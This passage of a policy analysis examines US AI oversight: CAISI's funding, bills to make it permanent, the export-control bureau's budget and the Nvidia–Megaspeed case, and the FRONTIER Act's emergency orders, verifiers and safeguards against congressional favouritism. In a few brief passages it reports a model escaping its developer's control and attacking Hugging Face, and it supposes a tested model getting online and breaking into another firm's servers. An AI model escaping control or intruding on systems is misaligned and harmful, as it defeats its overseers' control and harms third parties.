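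The Center also has a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer upgrades at federal agencies. Its funds for the year total about $15 million, including half of the loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy. Since May 2025 the fund's managers have given priority to full repayment, although they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work (MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026)). If the Center has to repay the full loan, it will owe the equivalent of a year's appropriation.

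President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would increase the Center's funding from $11.0 million, NIST's figure for the current level, to $28.0 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), the officials who presented the request in *NIST Budget Update*, said the extra money would pay for testing commercial systems and studying advanced Chinese models. The House bill would cut NIST's laboratory programmes, which include the Center, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million. The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither chamber's published summary sets a separate sum for the Center. Under the House bill, NIST could increase the Center's funding only by cutting its other laboratories more deeply.

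### The bill to make the Center permanent

No statute establishes the Center, which opened under the last president, so a president could close it without an act of Congress. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would put it into law under a third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee worked from, would have the Center evaluate models for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would take part by voluntary agreement. The bill gives the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. It lets the Center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. The bill expires five years after enactment,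 so the Center would then need Congress's approval again.

The bill would also require a company's consent before the Center published information the company had supplied, and it would bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the related activity. Some protection of this kind makes sense, because a developer that expects its test results to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will share as little as possible. But if a company's documents revealed a dangerous flaw to the Center, a regulator could not act on those documents. The bill does not make clear whether a regulator could act after obtaining the same documents by its own subpoena.

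H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Transformer's sources gave a procedural reason, that a House rule caps new bills at an amount set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the Center.

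Members also withdrew amendments to lift the cap on expert hires and to deal with the Center's loan. However, the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists successful amendments that added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking how far AI can carry out AI research by itself.

Even the $20 million would be only an authorization, and appropriators could still leave the Center at $10 million.

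The case for more money became more urgent in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing that week, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the Center could use more resources. Congress has not yet provided them.

### What a small budget does to a tester

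The Center has to ask companies for records, whereas a tax auditor or bank examiner can demand them. A company can refuse, delay, or offer a few days with a model just before its release. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline, so the models the Center tests may be safer than those it does not test.

The Center's budget affects how much it has to defer to the companies that do cooperate. In a hypothetical example, its staff find a flaw in a new model and must choose between warning the public and telling only the developer. They value the public warning at 3 points more, but they see a 20 per cent chance that the company will respond by withholding its next model. On a small budget, they could not study that model properly without the company's engineers and computers, so losing access would mean losing work worth 20 points. The expected loss is 4 points, so they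 tell only the developer. With more staff and computing power, they could test the next model themselves on the day of its release. Losing early access would then mean losing only 10 points, the expected loss would fall to 2, and they would warn the public. According to Fannie Mae's regulator, the company's managers wanted to keep the regulator dependent in this way.

An annual budget also makes hiring harder, because the Center cannot promise anyone a post beyond 11 December, when its current funding ends. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts the Center needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he proposed attracting them for "tours of duty". Short postings might work well for a technical office, but an evaluator who expects to return to industry in two years may be testing a future employer's model.

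Britain's AI Security Institute also has no direct regulatory powers, but it has almost six times the Center's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The safety documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the Center. But companies choose what to include in those documents, and the Center may have reported problems privately. The two bodies also differ in more than funding, since senior staff at the British institute have close ties to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services.

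### Who weakened the Center

Congress has limited the Center by setting a low funding ceiling in report language and by not establishing it in statute. But the most damaging decisions of 2026 came from the executive branch. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the Center's head. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the Center from publishing its assessments of models.

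The Center still has respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. It played only a marginal part when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, although it appears to have tested one of the models days before the company had to take it offline. The president's advisers fought over the controls, and some later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

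No public evidence links Congress's treatment of the Center to any particular company's gain or loss. A low budget plausibly helps every developer with a flawed model, but nobody can say which developers those are. The halt on publication makes the question harder to study because outsiders can no longer compare the Center's findings on different companies' models.

### A larger budget for export enforcement

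Unlike the Center, the Bureau of Industry and Security can require companies to get a licence before exporting controlled goods, including advanced AI chips, and can investigate sales that evade the rules. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without special permission. The Bureau could close much of a foreign market to Nvidia by refusing licences.

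Congress gave the Bureau $191 million in fiscal 2025. Since then the White House has twice asked for a large increase.

| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | about $303 million | $450.0 million |
| House bill | $303 million | $450 million |
| Senate bill | $211 million | $414.2 million |
| Final law | $235 million | not yet passed |

The House Appropriations Committee justified its 2026 figure for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by the need to counter China (House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272*). The Senate committee proposed a smaller rise of 10.5 per cent (Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025)), and the final law was closer to the Senate's figure. For 2027 the president asked for 91.5 per cent more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview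 of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats reported that the House bill would provide the full amount. The Senate's $414.2 million would be a 76 per cent rise.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the Senate bill, would give the Bureau no deadline for spending $94 million of that sum. This suits smuggling cases, which can run for years across several countries. However, a later Congress could cancel whatever remains, as Congress did with the tax agency's enforcement money. By mid-November, the committee's chair had not said whether or when members would debate the bill (The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)).

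Senate appropriators have also tried to get the Bureau better information. In July 2025 they adopted an amendment urging it to pay rewards to people who report illegal exports of AI chips to foreign adversaries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Rewarding employees who report suspicious orders would help offset the advantage that investigated companies usually have in getting their complaints heard. Outside lobbying for a larger budget also helps offset that advantage. For example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to appropriators in April supporting the president's request.

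These sums pay for enforcement against any exporter, and there is no evidence that appropriators had a particular company in mind. More agents can help catch smugglers, but they cannot stop a sale the government has approved.

### Licensed sales and the Megaspeed case

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months and had built a close relationship with Trump. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

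The Bureau's record on diverted chips is harder to judge. The best-documented recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department, according to *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

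Nvidia's lawyers may have gotten the agents off the case, or the agents may have found enough to justify a prosecution and transferred the case because the Justice Department prosecutes export crimes. The files would show whether the agents recommended the transfer and what prosecutors did next. Either way, the contact came from a company's lawyers, and nobody has reported that a member of Congress intervened for Nvidia or Megaspeed.

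### Congress after the Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed its directors.

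In response, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Huang then appeared at one private and one public hearing in early December. After the public hearing, held by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang's conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws rather than trust such executives, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Like Hatch in the Microsoft audit, Mast and Warren had no home-state link to the company, which is based in California.

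On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List. Lawmakers had criticised Commerce Secretary Lutnick for not acting sooner, but newspaper coverage and the intelligence findings were also putting pressure on the department, so Congress's criticism is only a possible factor in the listing.

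Nvidia also announced new compliance measures before Huang testified, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. It looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers as well. In Gordon and Hafer's model of nuclear companies, a firm spends less on politics once its problems are public. Nvidia did the opposite, perhaps because it faced hostile majorities in both chambers from January rather than a single inspector.

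The affair does not explain the Bureau's larger budget. The president had asked for the increase by April and the House had drafted its bill by June, while the Senate's November draft would have given the Bureau less than either had proposed.

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, may have the largest effect on Nvidia. Congress passes it almost every year, so members use it to carry measures that might not pass alone. By 1 December they were circulating text drawn from four bills on chip exports. The latest draft of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar companies from selling their most powerful chips to China or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both favoured adding chip restrictions.

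Unlike a spending rider, a ban in that law would not need renewing each year. It would remove the Bureau's and the president's discretion to license the sales. It would cover a category of chip, but only a few companies make such chips, so most of the cost would fall on Nvidia. That would be a much clearer effect on one firm than anything Congress has achieved through the Bureau's budget. It would also be public, and Nvidia could contest it.

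Democrats have promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership once they control the committees. They will then be able to subpoena the Commerce Department's records on Megaspeed. But the Justice Department usually refuses to hand over files from open investigations, so the committees may learn why the agents gave up the case well before they learn its outcome.

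## A proposed federal AI security office

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would add a federal regulator that could demand reports from AI developers, and would let the commerce secretary halt a model. At present, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has to ask developers for access to their models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. It is still in committee and Trahan is already rewriting it, but the July text is detailed enough to show where a member of Congress could influence a decision about one company. The bill would also put the strictest duties on so few companies that researchers could not test for favouritism in the usual ways.

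### One official and a handful of companies

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on what a developer's safety plan must contain, how private verifiers obtain licences, and which changes to a model count as substantial. The official would also receive incident reports and keep a register of large developers. The bill targets "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

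A developer's duties depend on its size, and larger companies must also meet the duties of smaller ones. Revenue and spending are measured over 36 months and include those of affiliates.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit; register |
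| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its precautions |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican sponsoring the bill, told Ripon Advance that it covers only a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft, released by Obernolte and Trahan in June, applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that draft would have covered. The July bill's top tier requires average annual revenue more than three times as high, so it probably covers about five companies. The examples below assume this inferred number.

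The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. Suppose the five companies spent $12 billion, $25 billion, $60 billion, $90 billion and $150 billion on AI over three years. Raising the spending test from $10 billion to $15 billion would appear to apply generally but would exempt only the company that spent $12 billion. She would have to propose the rule publicly and wait at least 180 days before it took effect, so rivals would have time to object.

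A very large developer would choose its own verifier from those the Under Secretary had licensed. The verifier would see the company's unredacted records, question its staff and judge whether its precautions were adequate. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks, partly because it does not write technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes such verification, adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed.

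However, the market for verifiers would be tiny. With five very large developers, a verifier that displeased one of them would lose a fifth of its potential customers for this work. Enron's auditor had a similar reason not to challenge its client. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly GAO report on whether the verifiers are independent.

A company's duty to hire a verifier also begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has capacity to take a client, so the duty never begins if she never licenses one. A rider that barred her from spending money on licences would suspend the bill's strictest requirement for every company it covers, while leaving the bill's text unchanged.

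### The power to halt a model

The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to stop or restrict a model if he found that developing, releasing or internally using it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. He would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need her agreement. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

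He could begin with a provisional order, which would rest on a preliminary judgement and last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless he renewed it on fresh findings. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Outside an emergency, the government would have weaker tools. The attorney general could sue a company for fines of up to $1 million a day if it broke the reporting rules or refused to let a verifier in. But the bill does not clearly let the Under Secretary order a company to make the changes a verifier recommends. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems early. Without that power, an official who sees a serious but not yet imminent danger may only be able to suggest changes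 or order a shutdown.

### Who could press the office

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although senators confirm the department's other under secretaries. The bill gives her no fixed term, so the secretary could presumably also dismiss her. Congress would therefore lack one of its usual means of control, while the White House could still easily influence her decisions through the secretary.

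The June draft gave the work to the existing Center, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office said would be formally established in law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft also offered the Center $300 million over three years, after which the transparency and audit rules would expire unless Congress renewed them. That $100 million a year would have been ten times the Center's current appropriation.

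The July bill authorizes no appropriations. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register, and does not specify whether she could spend them without an appropriation. For everything else, she would need money from the annual bill that funds the Commerce Department or from the department's existing funds. The appropriations subcommittees for commerce would then have the most direct influence over her, although the bill does not list them among the committees that must receive emergency orders.

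Several other committees want a part in governing AI. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees if Obernolte had filed it whole, so he and Trahan split it into separate bills.

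Rival bills would give the power to other agencies. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, wants the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. His bill, H.R. 9917, is with the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A third bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Committee leaders therefore have a stake in the outcome that is unrelated to safety, since the bill that passes will decide which committees oversee some of the richest companies in the world.

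The same interest has surfaced in a dispute over creating a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a House select committee. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues summarise. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee but lost the party leadership to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

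A single AI committee could build expertise that eight committees could not. But with one committee, five companies would need to win over only one chair, and that risk strengthens Feinstein's argument for overlapping committees.

A researcher could learn little about which companies had protectors in Congress from where they are headquartered. At least four of the five companies Hendrix names are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they share both of California's senators. Their local representatives do not necessarily shield them. Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that Congress needs "to get Jay's legislation done", referring to Jay Obernolte. Obernolte also represents a California district, but it is outside the Bay Area and runs from the edge of Los Angeles County across the Mojave Desert.

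Because there are so few companies, their chief executives also need a senator's help less. In September, the chief executives of all five companies and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump. AP reports that the accord relied largely on steps such as internal and external safety audits, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. A company that can reach the president directly can ask him for help with a decision by his commerce secretary.

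### From an incident to an order

In a hypothetical case, a developer is testing a new model internally when the model gets onto the internet and breaks into another firm's servers. The developer realises it has lost control of the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" even during a test. Lieu's bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it probably wouldn't cover this one.

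The table follows the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and assumes that the verifier concludes on day 10 that the danger is imminent and that the secretary acts on day 20. The openings for a member of Congress are inferences from the text, not reports of actual events.

| Day | Event | Opening for a member of Congress | What the bill makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Developer reports the incident | Tell the Under Secretary that it was minor | Yearly totals without names |
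| 13 | Verifier refers the danger to the secretary | Ask the secretary to wait | Nothing |
| 20 | Secretary issues a provisional order | Ask for narrower terms | Nothing |
| 23 | Four committees receive a copy | Call a hearing or threaten the budget | Nothing |
| 60 | Secretary rules on the developer's appeal | Write in support of the developer | Nothing |
| 65 | Last day to issue a final order | Ask for more time | The final order, if he issues one |
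| 155 | Final order expires | Oppose a renewal | The renewal, if there is one |

Pressure would be easiest to apply between days 13 and 20, because the secretary would have no deadline for answering the verifier and no duty to explain a refusal. The company would usually have warning of an order, because it would receive the verifier's reports and the secretary would normally have to give it notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing one. It could use that time to repair the model, seek help from its allies, or both.

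By day 23 the order would have reached the commerce committees of both chambers (Energy and Commerce in the House) and both judiciary committees. The bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so members of those committees would know about the case while customers and rivals might not. According to Lau and colleagues, a new House caucus on AI safety plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction and to use its members' contacts in industry and government to work out the causes. The caucus's inquiries could help the office as easily as hinder it.

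The company would be released after day 60 if the secretary delayed his decision long enough. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If each side uses its full time, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. The secretary cannot then issue another order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. A member of Congress could therefore free the company by persuading him to take another week to decide, without convincing him that the model was safe. The secretary would have to tell the four committees within seven days that the order had lapsed and why, but would not have to tell the public.

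The bill has much stronger safeguards against an unjustified order than against an unjustified refusal to issue one. A company that receives an order can have a hearing, see the evidence, apply to have the order lifted and challenge a final order in court. These protections matter because a secretary could use an emergency order to punish a developer the president disliked. But if the secretary wrongly leaves a dangerous model running, nobody has a comparable right to require an explanation.

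### Four ways to pay for it

Congress could fund the office in at least four ways. Fannie Mae's old regulator depended on a levy that Congress had to approve each year, while its successor sets its own levy. The table applies those and two other designs to the proposed office.

| Funding | Pressure it blocks | Pressure it leaves | Accountability it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | None | Cuts, riders, withheld money, shutdowns | None |
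| Levy that needs yearly approval | Complaints about the cost to taxpayers | Cuts, riders, withheld money, shutdowns | Very little |
| Levy outside appropriations | Yearly cuts, withheld money, shutdowns | A new law that lowers or caps the levy | Yearly review of how much the office charges and spends |
| Multi-year money | Shutdowns and one hostile budget | Cancellation of whatever remains | A later Congress has less say over spending |

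A shutdown would be unusually harmful to this office because its emergency orders expire so quickly. The 2025 funding lapse ran from 1 October to 12 November. If the secretary had served a provisional order on the first day of the lapse, it would have expired on 15 November, two days after staff returned. The department could probably keep a few people at work to protect life, but they would have to prepare a final order without most of their colleagues.

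A levy would cost these companies little. If the office needed $100 million a year and five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $20 million. That is about 0.6 per cent of the average of $3.3 billion a year that a company just meeting the top tier's test would spend on AI. If such companies lobbied for a smaller levy, they would more likely be seeking less scrutiny than savings. An equal levy would also give rivals a reason to watch the thresholds, because if one company escaped, the others would each pay $25 million.

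If the office were funded outside the yearly appropriations process, Congress could still cut its money by changing the law, as it did in 2025 when it lowered the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap. Multi-year money is even easier to take back, and the Internal Revenue Service lost more than nine-tenths of its enforcement fund that way. Both cuts required Congress to pass a law, however, which is harder than pressuring an agency through a clause in a committee report.

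New York also regulates frontier developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the state's RAISE Act among the laws the July bill targets, along with statutes in California and Illinois. New York put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which charges banks and insurers for their supervision. If the AI office follows the department's usual practice, developers will pay for it, although the state constitution still requires the legislature to appropriate the money. New York's legislators probably have less reason than California's to protect the developers, since most of them are based on the West Coast.

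Congress can also decide whom a budget cut helps by choosing what happens when officials miss a deadline. Under the Gottheimer bill, the government would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the review was late. A cut that slowed the reviewers would help every developer with a risky model. If developers instead had to wait for the review to finish, the same cut would hurt them and give them a reason to lobby for a well-staffed office. But an official could then block a harmless product by not finishing the review.

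Multi-year funding repaid by a levy seems the best compromise for the FRONTIER Act's office. It would keep the office open through an emergency and a single hostile budget, but the office would still have to return to Congress for money every few years. This is a judgement about the bill, since researchers have not compared the four designs directly. None of them would stop a secretary from leaving the office's money unspent, as the Bureau's acting director did.

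### Five companies instead of a thousand

Researchers who have found favouritism did so by comparing hundreds of companies. The hypothetical agency that policed 1,000 firms pursued 8 of the 200 with a committee link and 64 of the 800 without one. If the link made no difference and all the firms behaved alike, a gap at least this favourable to the linked firms would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

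Suppose an AI office oversees five companies, two of them with a link, and acts against three. The strongest possible sign of favouritism would be that it acted against the three unlinked companies and spared both linked ones. But there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so an office that picked at random would produce that result 10 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5 per cent before they rule out chance, so even complete protection of the linked companies would not meet that standard.

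Waiting for more incidents would help less than it seems, because the office would still be comparing the same two linked companies with the same three unlinked ones. If the linked companies were simply more careful, the record would wrongly suggest favouritism even after 20 incidents over several years.

Other tests have similar problems:

- When a California senator leaves a committee, at least four of the five companies lose the link at once, which leaves at most one for comparison.
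- Repeating the analysis with an irrelevant committee would prove nothing if a California senator sat on that one too, because the same companies would count as linked.
- Comparing the strength of cases needs many cases, and the secretary might issue no emergency orders for years.

Outsiders would not have the data, because the bill requires the Under Secretary's yearly incident report to leave out company names and exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. The public would see redacted versions of the regular assessments, but not the urgent reports that verifiers send between assessments. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a description of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the escape.

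### Records that could replace the tests

With so few companies, it makes more sense to compare what officials did in a case with what a rule, a verifier or a lottery required. A company's size or honesty cannot distort that comparison much, because it is between two judgements of the same facts. All the proposals below are inferences from the bill and the earlier cases, and officials or companies could evade any of them.

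#### Published triggers

The secretary could publish in advance the test results or events that would normally lead to an order. A reviewer could then list every case that met these criteria and check which ones led to action. But the bill gives the secretary a reason not to publish them. If he has published methods for judging a danger, he must prepare a technical assessment that applies them before he makes a final finding, a step he can otherwise skip.

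Companies could adjust their tests to keep results just below a trigger, and officials could reclassify an incident as something milder. A cluster of results just below a trigger would be a warning sign, but five companies would take years to produce enough results to reveal such a cluster. Fixed triggers would also miss unforeseen dangers, so the secretary would need the freedom to depart from them, provided he gave written reasons.

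#### A log of contacts

Officials could record every contact they receive about a named company and publish the log after a delay. The log should cover more than letters from Congress, because Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators in the Megaspeed case, and a party's campaign committee supplied part of the complaint in the Gmail dispute. Many letters are already public, including one listed by Hendrix and Jackson in which Representative Delia Ramirez and 26 other Democrats questioned 12 technology contractors by name. The log could add private calls in which someone asks an official to hold off.

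An official could hide a call by taking it on a personal phone, or the caller could ring the White House instead. Congress could make hiding calls riskier by letting a court set aside a decision if an unlogged contact came to light. A log would still miss influence that requires no call, such as when the secretary already knows what a committee chair wants.

#### Written reasons for inaction

The secretary would already have to explain in writing why he issued an order, lifted one or refused to lift one. Congress could require him to do the same whenever he declined to act on a verifier's referral. This would be the most useful addition because it would produce the kind of record that Senator Blumenthal requested from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a list of cases in which an agency's leaders overruled their own experts. Even two or three declined referrals for one company would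 justify a closer look, without any statistical analysis.

Officials could most easily avoid writing reasons by never deciding. A deadline of, say, 14 days, after which silence counted as a refusal, would prevent this. Officials could still write "insufficient evidence" on every file, and verifiers could stop making referrals for fear of losing customers. A hostile committee could also misuse the reasons for inaction by picking out one disfavoured company's file and demanding that the secretary act.

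#### Inspections by lottery

The Under Secretary could choose which company to examine by lottery. The bill lets her order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, which probably gives her enough authority. If she drew one of the five companies each month, a given company would have about a 7 per cent chance of not being drawn for a year, so a one-year gap would prove little. The chance of a two-year gap would be less than half of 1 per cent, and the company's behaviour could not explain it because the draw would be random.

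Officials who wanted to help a company could warn it, send inexperienced staff or end the inspection after a day. The record would therefore have to include the date, how many hours they spent and which systems they opened. Holding the draw in public would stop them from repeating it until they got the result they wanted.

#### Outside reviewers

GAO could read a sample of the office's files, including declined referrals, in addition to studying the market for verifiers. It has the staff and security clearances, but it works for Congress, whose members might be the source of the pressure. The Commerce Department's inspector general would be closer to the files. But a company can turn an inspector general's inquiry against its regulator, as Fannie Mae's lobbyists did by drafting the request for one.

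Employees could also report incidents through a confidential channel that the bill would set up for the public, but the Under Secretary would only have to review reports from developers. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. Employees would be safer if Congress also barred companies from punishing them for using the channel.

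State attorneys general may be the best outside check, because neither Congress nor the president controls their budgets. Under the bill, they could choose to receive incident reports, verifiers' reports and referrals, and could sue a company for fines, but they could not issue an emergency order. A federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend the state's case, so a lenient U.S. attorney general could sue first and then settle cheaply. If the settlement were binding, the state's case would probably stay suspended.

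The rewritten bill could strengthen this check. Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. She has not published the new text. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report, the bill would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The reported changes do not include funding for the office or Senate confirmation of its head.

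If state laws remain in force, New York's office and the federal one could review the same incident. Suppose that over five years they both reviewed 12 incidents and agreed on eight. If the federal office was more lenient in the other four, and all four involved one company, investigators would know which cases to examine. The disagreements would justify an investigation but would not prove favouritism, because state officials have political loyalties too and the two laws may define an incident differently. The July version of the bill would prevent this comparison by stopping states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects.
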